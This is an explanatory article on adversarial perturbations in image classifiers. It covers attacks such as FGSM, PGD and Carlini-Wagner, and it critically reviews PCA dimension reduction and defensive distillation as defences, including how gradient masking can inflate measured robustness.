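# Dimension reduction and gradient smoothing as architectural defences against adversarial perturbations

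## Adversarial perturbations and why input size and gradients matter

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The usual setting is image classification, where a neural network that labels a photograph correctly may give a different and confident answer after an attacker alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and co-workers reported the effect in deep networks in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) summarises the 2013 findings that the same altered image often fools networks with other architectures or training data, and that simple linear classifiers are also vulnerable.

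One family of defences changes the model so that its output is less sensitive to changes in the input. Dimension reduction maps the input to fewer numbers, or to a lower-dimensional set of inputs, before classification. Gradient smoothing covers any change to the model that makes its output vary less, or less abruptly, with its input. Both are meant to push misclassified inputs further from the original input, but they can instead leave those inputs where they were and stop the usual attacks from finding them. Measured accuracy under attack rises in either case, so judging these defences depends heavily on the details of the attacks.

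### What the attacker may do

Let x be an input, a list of d numbers, and let δ be the attacker's change to it. The attack succeeds when the model gives x + δ a wrong label and the size of δ, measured by a norm, stays within a perturbation budget ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move every pixel by a tenth of the range. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 is far stricter, since a change of that size to one pixel uses it up. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that if the typical change per pixel stays the same, the ℓ2 length grows with √d, so an ℓ2 budget has to grow with the image to allow the same change per pixel.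 Neither norm perfectly measures what people see, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and they use these norms mainly because earlier work did.

Three datasets recur in the experiments. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 inputs. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, or 3,072 inputs. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and a typical network for it has more than 100,000 inputs. Common ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10.

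A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Untargeted attacks are easier, so robustness to them is a stronger claim. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) still preferred targeted attacks on ImageNet, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not be a meaningful failure.

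Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker has only the model's outputs or a substitute model. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and applies it to another, so they don't need the target's gradients. Athalye and colleagues hold that a credible threat model must assume that the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. They add that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not increase robustness.

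Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated budget. It is an upper bound on true robustness, because a better attack might lower it. Carlini and Wagner contrast it with a proof, which gives a lower bound but is much harder to obtain. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the finished defence and runs against all of it.

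### Three attacks and one defence

Most white-box attacks change the input x to increase the model's loss L(x, y). Training minimizes this loss, which is low when the model gives the correct label y a high probability. The input gradient ∇ₓL contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each input value, so the sign of each entry shows whether to increase or decrease that pixel to raise the loss.

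The **fast gradient sign method** (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attack moves every pixel up or down by the maximum allowed amount, ε. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this single step raised one network's error to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

**Projected gradient descent** (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the result back inside the perturbation budget whenever it leaves. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from a random point near the image. They restarted it 100,000 times on individual test images and found many separate maxima with nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack limited to gradients would do much better. Their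 evidence is experimental, and they acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima could exist.

The **Carlini-Wagner attack** searches for the smallest perturbation that reaches a target class, whereas FGSM and PGD work within a fixed limit on perturbation size. Its ℓ2 version minimises ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f falls to zero once the target class has the highest logit (the class score before softmax converts scores into probabilities). A binary search sets the constant c. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f, and the best and worst differed by a factor of three in the quality of the perturbations. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss that most networks train on, for a reason discussed below that bears directly on gradient smoothing.

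**Adversarial training** puts an attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two levels:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and E for the average over the data. In practice, each training step runs PGD on the current batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed versions. With seven PGD steps, as they used on CIFAR-10, one update takes several times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean images correctly and 89.3% under their strongest attack at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack at ε = 8/255. The wider of their two CIFAR-10 networks reaches 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so the defence reduces clean accuracy. A year later, Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 defence,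 measured 47% accuracy, and could not push it below the figure originally claimed.

The MNIST result deserves less weight because, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, rounding each MNIST pixel to black or white gives a similarly robust model without adversarial training. They suggest that this peculiarity of MNIST may explain why white-box robustness is so hard to carry over to ImageNet. The same doubt applies to any defence that coarsens its input and reports success on MNIST alone.

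### The linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the vulnerability with a linear score, w · x, in which each input value has a weight. A perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker maximises the score by moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Each input then adds ε|wᵢ|, so no contributions cancel and the total shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. As the image grows, the budget per pixel stays fixed, but each new pixel adds a term to the sum.

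If the weights are all of equal size and the weight vector has Euclidean length 1, each weight has magnitude 1/√d, their absolute values add up to √d, and the shift is ε√d. At ε = 0.1, the shift is 2.8 for the 784 inputs of MNIST and 5.5 for the 3,072 inputs of CIFAR-10. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, with equal probability, the average shift is zero and its standard deviation is 0.1, whatever the size of the image. The chosen perturbation on an MNIST image thus has 28 times the effect of a typical random one. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this in practice when networks they had trained on noisy images still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM inputs.

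Real linear classifiers behave this way. A logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error misclassified 99% of them under FGSM at ε = 0.25. For a linear model like this one, FGSM gives the exact worst-case perturbation within the budget.

Early analysis overstated how fast the problem grows with input size. Goodfellow and colleagues held the average weight constant, which makes the shift grow in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that typical weights shrink as a layer gains inputs, because standard initialisation gives them a variance of 1/d. With that correction the growth is √d, as in the worked example. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also extend the argument to deep networks. For a small enough budget, the loss rises by about ε times a norm of the input gradient, which is the sum of its absolute entries for an ℓ∞ attack and its Euclidean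 length for an ℓ2 attack. They prove that before training this norm grows with √d in almost all common feedforward architectures. In their experiments, the dependence persisted after both ordinary and PGD training and faded only under strong regularisation.

These arguments assume that a deep network is roughly linear near an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on networks that are exactly linear within each of many small regions of input space. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many such regions, and FGSM directions crossed more of them than random directions did. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation. The result rules out exact linearity around an image, but not approximate linearity, since neighbouring regions can have similar slopes. Carlini and Wagner found evidence of approximate linearity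 along the straight line from a test image to its adversarial version. The target class's logit was close to linear along this line, with a correlation above 0.9 over 1,000 images on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

A designer can defend a model by removing terms from the sum of absolute weights, so that the attacker has fewer directions to push in, or by making the terms smaller, so that each direction matters less. These two ideas motivate most of the designs in this field.

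The linear case already shows that both ideas have a limitation. If an attacker could move only within 100 random directions out of 784, the best ℓ2 attack on the score above would keep about √(100/784), or 36%, of its effect. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) studies attackers restricted to a fixed subspace of the input in this way. Dimension reduction as a defence, however, leaves the attacker in control of all 784 pixels and only removes some combinations of them from what the classifier uses. If the classifier behind the reduction has weights of length 1 on the 100 remaining directions, an ℓ2 attacker who works within those directions achieves the full shift of ε. Dimension reduction therefore helps only if an attacker has to move further within the directions it keeps to change the label.

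Shrinking the weights does not by itself make a linear classifier more robust. Dividing every weight and the threshold by ten reduces the gradient tenfold but leaves every label the same. The smallest ℓ∞ change that flips the label is exactly the margin, which is the distance between the score and the threshold, divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Scaling both by the same factor leaves this ratio unchanged. The margin also weakens the argument that larger images are more vulnerable, because extra pixels can carry extra evidence and so increase the margin. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues remark that higher resolution ought to help an image classifier, and they conclude that the vulnerability probably comes from the networks rather than the images.

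### When a small gradient misleads

A linear score has the same gradient everywhere. The gradient of a deep network belongs to one point, and a short distance away it may be quite different. A loss with a single input makes this plain:

L(x) = sigmoid(200(x − 0.05)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

At x = 0 the loss is about 0.00005 and its gradient about 0.009. A linear estimate from that gradient gives a rise of about 0.0009 over a step of 0.1, but the actual rise is almost 1. The curve is flat at x = 0, climbs steeply around x = 0.05, where its slope is 50, and is flat again by x = 0.1. Judged by its gradient at the data point, this model would seem robust to a perturbation that takes the loss from near its minimum to near its maximum.

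An attacker who moves in proportion to the gradient would barely leave x = 0. FGSM would still succeed because it uses only the gradient's sign, which is correct. If 200 is replaced with 4,000, however, the gradient at zero drops below 10⁻⁸³, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the sign is lost as well, even though the model is no safer. Ruling out such a jump requires a limit on the slope along the whole step, which a Lipschitz bound provides.

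Ordinary networks show the same pattern without any defence. Carlini and Wagner measured the average gradient of a cross-entropy objective at about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a factor of roughly half a million. This is why cross-entropy performed poorly among their seven objectives, and why they used logits, which change steadily between the two points.

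A model exhibits *gradient masking* when its gradients are useless to an attacker but adversarial inputs remain nearby. Papernot, Jha and colleagues introduced the term in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), where they tried to fool classifiers that they could query but not inspect. They used the target to label a small set of images and trained a substitute network on the results. They then created new images by changing each existing image in a direction to which the substitute was sensitive, and repeated the labelling and training. FGSM perturbations computed on the final substitute fooled a commercial classifier hosted by MetaMind 84% of the time. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the method to targets that are not neural networks.

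An attack that uses a substitute model doesn't need the target's gradients, so hiding them does not protect against it. Papernot and colleagues showed this on a network trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15. A direct FGSM attack at 0.4 succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 71% when the attack was made through a substitute. A network trained at 0.3 resisted both versions of an attack at 0.3, with success rates near 1%. They concluded that defending against finite perturbations is more promising than defending against infinitesimal ones. The contrast is sound, but the second network was probably weaker than it looked, since every attack used a single gradient step. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget show no robustness to PGD.

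Tramèr and colleagues explain how that can happen. A network trained against a one-step attack can either become robust or curve its loss surface near the data so that a single gradient step no longer gives an effective attack. An ImageNet network trained this way did the latter. One-step perturbations computed on the network itself caused 26.6% errors, while those computed on an undefended network caused 36.3%, though an attacker with full knowledge ought to do better than one without. The network's gradients were larger than those of its ordinary counterpart, with an average norm of 0.17 against 0.10, but they pointed in the wrong direction for an attack.

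Gradient masking is therefore not limited to flat loss surfaces. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it as the local gradient failing to align usefully with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues use the term *obfuscated gradients* only for masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design, whether its gradients are broken, random, or vanishing and exploding.

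Gradient smoothing is particularly at risk of masking because it aims for a flat loss surface, which is a common form of masking. The survey *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) describes defences that smooth the model's output until the attacker's gradients are close to zero, and notes that transfer attacks can evade any defence that leaves the wrong predictions in place. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) reports this problem with label smoothing, which trains a network to be less than fully certain. The loss becomes smooth only in a small neighbourhood of the training data, and measured robustness is too high. Whether smoothing gives real robustness depends on how far the smoothness extends relative to the perturbation budget ε.

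### What counts as an architectural defence

Strictly, an architectural defence changes what the model computes. It may change the input layer, the activation functions or the output layer, or constrain the function that the layers can form together. The literature draws the category more broadly. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) classes as "model modification" both Parseval networks, which constrain the weights of each layer, and two methods that alter only the training: gradient regularisation and defensive distillation. This broader grouping is reasonable because a training penalty that flattens the loss has the same aim as an activation function that flattens it, and the same tests apply to both. The survey also includes detectors in this class, but they differ from the other methods because they flag suspicious inputs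 and leave the classifier as sensitive as before.

Wrappers also count as architectural defences. A wrapper is a processing step in front of an unchanged classifier, such as a filter that compresses the image or rounds its pixel values. If g is the wrapper and f the classifier, a white-box attacker faces the single function f(g(x)), with g as its first layer.

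## Projecting inputs onto principal components

The simplest way to reduce the dimension of an input is a linear map. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard method that provides one by describing the data in new coordinates, ordered by variance. The first principal component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. There are as many components as input dimensions. Keeping only the first k coordinates reduces each image to k numbers. On MNIST, the first 331 of the 784 components account for 99% of the variance.

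Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, proposed PCA as a defence. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Subtract the average training image from every image and compute the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of pixels varies together.
2. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix, which are the principal components, and its eigenvalues λ, which are the variances along them.
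3. Keep the k components with the largest variances and write them as the rows of a matrix B, so that Bx is the list of k coordinates for image x.
4. Train a new classifier h on the projected training images, and classify every later input x as h(Bx).

The designer has to impose the projection, even though the first layer of a neural network is already a linear map and could learn it. Bhagoji and colleagues consider whether this makes the design redundant, and answer that ordinary training minimises error on unperturbed data, an objective that does not favour the projection.

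### Why low-variance components help an attacker

The argument is clearest for a linear score. If a component has variance λ and the classifier gives it a weight a, its contribution to the score typically varies by a√λ. A low-variance component therefore needs a large weight, proportional to 1/√λ, to influence the score as much as the others. An attacker's budget limits the length of the perturbation, regardless of how much images naturally vary in its direction. A small perturbation along a low-variance component with a large weight therefore changes the score a lot.

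Suppose a classifier uses two components with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and gives them weights of 0.1 and 10. Each then contributes about 1 to the score of a typical image. The weight vector has a length of about 10, so an attacker who changes the input along it can move the score by 1 with an ℓ2 change of about 0.1. If the classifier uses only the first component, moving the score by 1 requires a change of 10, which is 100 times as large.

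The distance to a wrong label grows by less, because the classifier also loses evidence. An image that lies one standard deviation towards its own class on both components has a score of 2, and a change of 0.2 brings the score to zero. With the first component alone, the score is 1 and the change needed is 10, which is fifty times larger. This gain depends on the two variances being very unequal. With standard deviations of 10 and 5 and weights of 0.1 and 0.2, the distance to a wrong label is 8.9 with both components and 10 with the first alone, so the projection discards half of the evidence and increases the distance by only about 12%.

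Bhagoji and colleagues looked for this pattern in a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to favour a wide margin between classes. On MNIST, many components with very low variance had large weights, and the weights tended to fall as the variance rose. The first component was an exception and had the largest weight, because it lies close to the line between the class averages. When they trained the SVM on projected data, the relationship between variance and weight mostly disappeared.

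They also tried a gradual version called *anti-whitening*. Whitening rescales every component to the same variance, while anti-whitening exaggerates the differences by multiplying each coordinate by λ^(c/2) for some positive c. SVM training penalises the sum of the squared weights, so after anti-whitening the penalty for a weight of a on an original component is a²/λᶜ instead of a². In the example above, the penalty on the second weight is originally 10,000 times that on the first, and with c = 1 it is 100 million times as large. The classifier can still use the low-variance component if the benefit outweighs the penalty. Dropping a component is equivalent to making its penalty infinite, and stronger ordinary regularisation raises the penalty on all components by the same factor.

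Anti-whitening with c = 2 performed about as well as PCA with 40 components on a small neural network. A one-step ℓ2 gradient attack at distance 1.0 succeeded 17.1% of the time against anti-whitening and 16.7% against PCA. At distance 1.5, the rates were 34.4% and 39.2%. Accuracy on clean images was 97.3% with anti-whitening and 96.7% with PCA. The comparison covers only a weak attack, but since anti-whitening keeps all 784 dimensions, the defence seems to work by discouraging large weights on low-variance components, not by reducing the number of inputs.

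### Results against an informed attacker

Projecting onto principal components does not mask gradients. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is exactly Bᵀ times the gradient with respect to the projected coordinates, where B is the projection matrix. Any standard attack can therefore be applied to the whole classifier, and Bhagoji and colleagues tested their defence this way. They want the nearest adversarial examples to be further away, and state that they are not trying to make them hard to compute.

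For the linear SVM, a formula gives the nearest misclassified point in ℓ2 distance, so the measured success rate is exact, and no better attack could lower the robust accuracy. The other main tests use a fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the layer before, with two hidden layers of 100 units each. The table gives white-box results on MNIST, as shares of the images each model classified correctly before the attack.

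| Model and attack | Size of change | Success without PCA | Success with PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, exact attack (k = 80) | ℓ2, 0.5 | 99.0% | 19.8% |
| Network, one gradient step (k = 40) | ℓ2, 1.0 | 41.4% | 16.7% |
| Network, FGSM (k = 40) | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 41.6% | 10.1% |
| Network, FGSM (k = 40) | ℓ∞, 0.11 | 91.6% | 48.9% |
| Network, Carlini-Wagner (k = 40) | ℓ2, 1.0 | about 65% | 29.5% |
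| Network, Carlini-Wagner (k = 40) | ℓ2, 1.5 | about 90% | 63.8% |

The improvement is much larger for the SVM than for the network. The ℓ2 change that makes the SVM misclassify half of the test set rose from 0.16 to 0.95, almost sixfold. For the network, the change at which the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeds 90% of the time rose from 1.5 to 2.16, a factor of 1.44. The SVM also had more room for improvement because it was far more fragile without the defence.

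The defence reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly. With 80 components the SVM's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90.6%, and with 40 components the network's fell from 97.5% to 96.7%. With 60 components the network lost 0.1 points. The defence also worked to some extent outside image classification, on a dataset in which 561 measurements from smartphone sensors are used to identify which of six activities a person is doing. Keeping 70 components reduced the success of the exact attack on an SVM from 77.3% to 48.3% at a distance of 0.5, and accuracy fell from 96.7% to 94.4%.

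The defence looks far stronger against an attacker who does not know about the projection. When Bhagoji and colleagues computed perturbations on the undefended SVM and applied them to the version with 80 components, only 2% succeeded at a distance of 0.5, compared with 19.8% for the informed attacker. The projection removes most of a perturbation that relies on the discarded components, which an informed attacker avoids.

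The most important limitation, which they acknowledge, is that PCA brought only a marginal improvement on a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the whole image. They suspect that PCA removes local information that the filters rely on. Since the best image classifiers at the time were convolutional, PCA did little for the models that most needed a defence. They suggested trying nonlinear reductions such as autoencoders.

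### The 2017 re-test

Later the same year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested the PCA defence along with nine other proposals. They trained 26 fully connected networks with the same architecture as the original, keeping between 9 and 784 components. They then attacked each network with a targeted version of their ℓ2 attack and compared the average distance to the adversarial examples they found.

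The network that kept 25 components was the hardest to attack. Fooling it took a perturbation nearly three times as long, on average, as fooling the network that kept all 784. Networks with more than 25 components classified at least 97% of clean images correctly, and those with fewer were less accurate. The re-test confirmed that the projection makes this kind of network more robust, and by a larger factor than the original figures for 40 components suggest, although the two papers used different attacks and measures.

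Carlini and Wagner then compared these networks with an undefended convolutional network. The convolutional network was more accurate, at 99.5%, and its adversarial examples were further from the original images than those of even the best PCA network. Changing the architecture would therefore have been a better way to make a digit classifier robust than adding the projection.

This comparison changes two things, so they also ran one with the architecture fixed. They projected each image onto its leading components, converted the result back into an image, and trained a convolutional network on these reconstructions. With at least 25 components, the network reached 99% accuracy, but it was no more robust than a convolutional network trained on the original images. They concluded that limiting an attacker to the leading components is not an effective defence.

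That conclusion is right for convolutional networks but too broad for the others, where the measurements behind it show a threefold gain. This difference fits the explanation based on weights, because a convolutional layer uses the same small filter at every position, which may already prevent it from putting a very large weight on one low-variance component of the whole image. Its adversarial examples would then depend mostly on components that PCA keeps. In any case, the successful attacks on heavily reduced inputs show that adversarial perturbations do not have to use low-variance components, although one method for detecting them is based on the idea that they do.

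### Detecting attacks by their components

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using PCA to detect adversarial images without changing the classifier. They had found that adversarial images have larger coordinates than natural ones on the low-variance components. Carlini and Wagner repeated the measurement on MNIST by averaging the absolute value of each coordinate over many images. They found no difference between natural and adversarial images on the leading components, but a substantial difference on the last ones.

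Carlini and Wagner traced the detector's success on MNIST to the way the dataset was made. Its creators centred smaller images of digits on a 28 × 28 grid, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. The last principal components consist mainly of these pixels, and the last 74 together hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. An attack that does not avoid the border makes some of these pixels slightly positive, which produces coordinates that natural digits never have. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images. Even on MNIST, an attacker could evade the detector by changing only the leading components.

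The same border may have made the PCA classifier look better than it is. In a fully connected network, a first-layer weight on a pixel that is zero in every training image has zero gradient, so training never adjusts it. Unless the training procedure shrinks all weights, this weight keeps its random starting value, which an attacker can exploit. PCA removes these weights without reducing accuracy. All the published results discussed here for PCA with fully connected networks come from MNIST, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to images without an empty border.

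### Whether smaller inputs are safer in general

PCA removes particular directions. A broader claim is that any reduction in the number of inputs makes a classifier more robust, and some results in high-dimensional geometry seem to support it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, start with data on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Suppose that a classifier assigns some class at most half of the surface. However it draws the boundary, the share of the surface within a distance ε of the other labels is at least

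1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

If the images of a class are spread evenly over the sphere, then whatever the classifier, at least 62% of them in 100 dimensions and at least 99.6% in 1,000 dimensions are misclassified or within ε = 0.1 of a point with another label.

Real images have pixel values between 0 and 1, so they lie in a cube with n dimensions. For ℓ2 changes in the cube, the share of a class that is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε is at least

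1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

Here U is the class's highest probability density in the cube. The published theorem contains a typo, so the exponent is the corrected one that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*) derive from the original proof. The formula does not include the number of dimensions, n, but a fixed ε allows less change per pixel as n grows. For a class spread evenly over the cube, U is 1 and the formula gives 99.3% at ε = 1. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 change of length 1 is about 0.018 per value.

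Natural images are far from evenly spread. A class that fills only a fraction v of the cube has a density of at least 1/v somewhere, and if v is tiny, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. To estimate v for each class, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues computed the principal components, fitted a box around the images with sides along those components, and multiplied the lengths of the sides. Most sides are very short, so the volume shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs n, as e^(−λn), where λ is now the rate of shrinkage. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average rate was 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96.

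With these values, the theorem guarantees adversarial examples only when the typical change per value exceeds √(λ/π), which is 0.50 at the smaller size and 0.96 at the larger. The values range from 0 to 1, so changes this large could replace the image entirely. The volume estimates are rough because the method needs more images than inputs, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had to generate at least 30,000 altered copies per class. But the attacks they measured typically changed each value by 0.01 or less, so no plausible error in the volumes would make the theorem apply.

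A theorem of this kind could not show that reducing the dimension helps, because it gives only a minimum level of vulnerability, and lowering that minimum does not make any particular classifier robust. PCA also discards the directions in which a class is narrowest, and robustness depends on classes being narrow. Pal and co-workers, whose result Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues build on, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in an exponentially small volume. Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that the main cause of adversarial vulnerability is the distribution of the data, not its dimension.

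Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who attribute adversarial vulnerability to the network instead, varied the input size without changing the content of the images. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, then trained convolutional networks of the same size and nearly the same structure on each version. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on image size, but without strong regularisation, vulnerability grew roughly in step with the gradient norm. The perturbations were only 0.08% of the pixel range, about one-fortieth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10, so the results are evidence about the region where a linear approximation works best.

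A network trained on enlarged images could avoid this loss of robustness by averaging each block of copied pixels, which recovers the small image exactly. It would then be as robust per pixel as a network trained on small images. Networks do not learn this solution through ordinary training, just as they do not learn the PCA projection. With PGD training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every image size, so PGD-trained networks do about as well as if they had learned to average the blocks.

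Copying pixels to enlarge an image adds no information, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank high-resolution photographs to between 64 and 400 pixels per side, which gave the larger versions more real detail. They trained 192 networks on three tasks: recognising vegetable seeds, recognising 30 kinds of food, and identifying which of ten AI systems generated an image. For each network, they found the mean squared change per value at which 90% of the correctly classified images had an adversarial example.

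As images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network at each size fell about sixfold on the food images and more than twentyfold on the AI-generated ones. The number of inputs, d, grew 39-fold. If vulnerability grew with √d and the margin stayed the same, the mean squared change would also fall 39-fold, so the extra detail seems to have made up for part of the loss of robustness in these cases.

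The result for the food images is reversed when the perturbation is measured by its total ℓ2 length. This length grew from about 2.0 to 5.2 as the images got larger, because a smaller change per value was spread over many more values. On the AI-generated images it grew only from 0.9 to 1.2, and for one undefended network it shrank from 0.30 to 0.20. Whether larger images are more vulnerable can therefore depend on whether the perturbation budget grows with the image. The change per pixel is more relevant for a person looking at a photograph, and by that measure the smaller images were safer.

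One of the four architectures complicates the explanation based on the network. It uses a frozen CLIP image encoder, which receives 224 × 224 pixels whatever the size of the original. With no defence, its mean squared change on the food images still fell by a factor of 6.5 between 64 and 400 pixels. The encoder's weights and number of inputs stayed the same, so wider first layers cannot explain the drop. The attacker did have more freedom at 400 pixels, since the larger image can hold fine patterns that a 64-pixel image cannot. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the overall trend comes mainly from the geometry of the data or from the networks.

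In these experiments the attacker changes the small image directly. A defender who shrinks the input receives a full-size image that the attacker controls, so robustness depends heavily on the method of shrinking. If the defender averages blocks of pixels, the mean squared change cannot increase, and the classifier keeps the per-pixel robustness of one that receives small images. If the defender instead keeps one pixel from each block, the attacker needs to change only those pixels. With 6 × 6 blocks, this reduces the mean squared change needed across the full-size image by a factor of 36 and cancels most or all of the benefit of shrinking.

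A related difference appears inside networks, which usually shrink the image from layer to layer. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on CIFAR-10, with 20 networks for each. Networks that averaged neighbouring values were more robust than those that skipped positions or kept only the largest value, at almost the same accuracy. The benefit was smaller than their theory predicts, because training increased the gradients of the averaging networks to about ten times their initial size.

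The main argument against shrinking real images is that it can reduce accuracy. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count attacks only on images that a network classifies correctly, and their networks for small images typically classified fewer correctly, so a network for large images could still be right more often overall against very small perturbations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured both accuracy and vulnerability on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, grouped into 12 classes. PGD training on the full-size photographs gave a much better trade-off between the two than PGD training on shrunken versions, because shrinking had discarded detail that a robustly trained network could use.

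## Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation changes how the softmax, the last step of a classifier, works during training. It leaves the input alone, unlike a PCA defence, which changes the classifier's first step. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) to smooth a network so that small changes to an image have less effect on its output.

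The softmax turns the logits z₁, …, z_N into probabilities for N classes. A parameter T, the temperature, controls how spread out these probabilities are:

Fᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ(x)/T) / Σₗ exp(zₗ(x)/T)

Ordinary networks use T = 1. Raising T moves the probabilities towards 1/N without changing their order. For a CIFAR-10 network, Papernot and colleagues found that the highest of the ten probabilities averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40.

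Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers had introduced distillation as a way to compress networks. A small network learns from the probabilities that a large one produces, which carry more information than the correct label alone. If a badly written 7 gets a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, for example, the small network also learns that the image resembles a 1. The defensive version keeps both networks the same size:

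1. Train a network, the teacher, on the correct labels with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on every training image and record its probabilities at the same T. These are the soft labels.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature of the second network to 1 and use it to classify new images.

### The smoothing argument

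Papernot and colleagues supported the design with a formula for how much each probability changes with each input value:

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

They argued that raising T shrinks all of these derivatives if the logits stay fixed. They expected the network to keep this low sensitivity after the temperature returns to 1, because changing the temperature doesn't change the weights. They called this an intuition that needed further formal analysis.

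Both steps are doubtful. The factor 1/T falls as T rises, but for a confident prediction the product of the probabilities rises faster. With two classes and a logit gap of 10, the probability changes by about 0.00005 per unit of logit gap at T = 1 and about 0.02 at T = 10, so the higher temperature makes the output over 400 times more sensitive. The second step fails because the logits change when a network trains at a different temperature.

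The soft labels were also meant to discourage overconfidence and help the network generalise. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that the second network reaches its lowest loss when it matches the teacher's probabilities exactly, so perfect training would bring no improvement over the teacher. They attributed the improvement they measured to imperfect training.

### The reported results

In their main test, Papernot and colleagues used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few input values by a large amount. The attack uses the derivatives of the network's outputs to rank the input values, sets the most useful ones to an extreme value, and repeats until the network predicts the target class. They let it change at most 112 values per image. They attacked 100 images from each dataset and targeted all nine wrong classes for each image, which gave 900 attempts per network.

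| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91.00% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67.00% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

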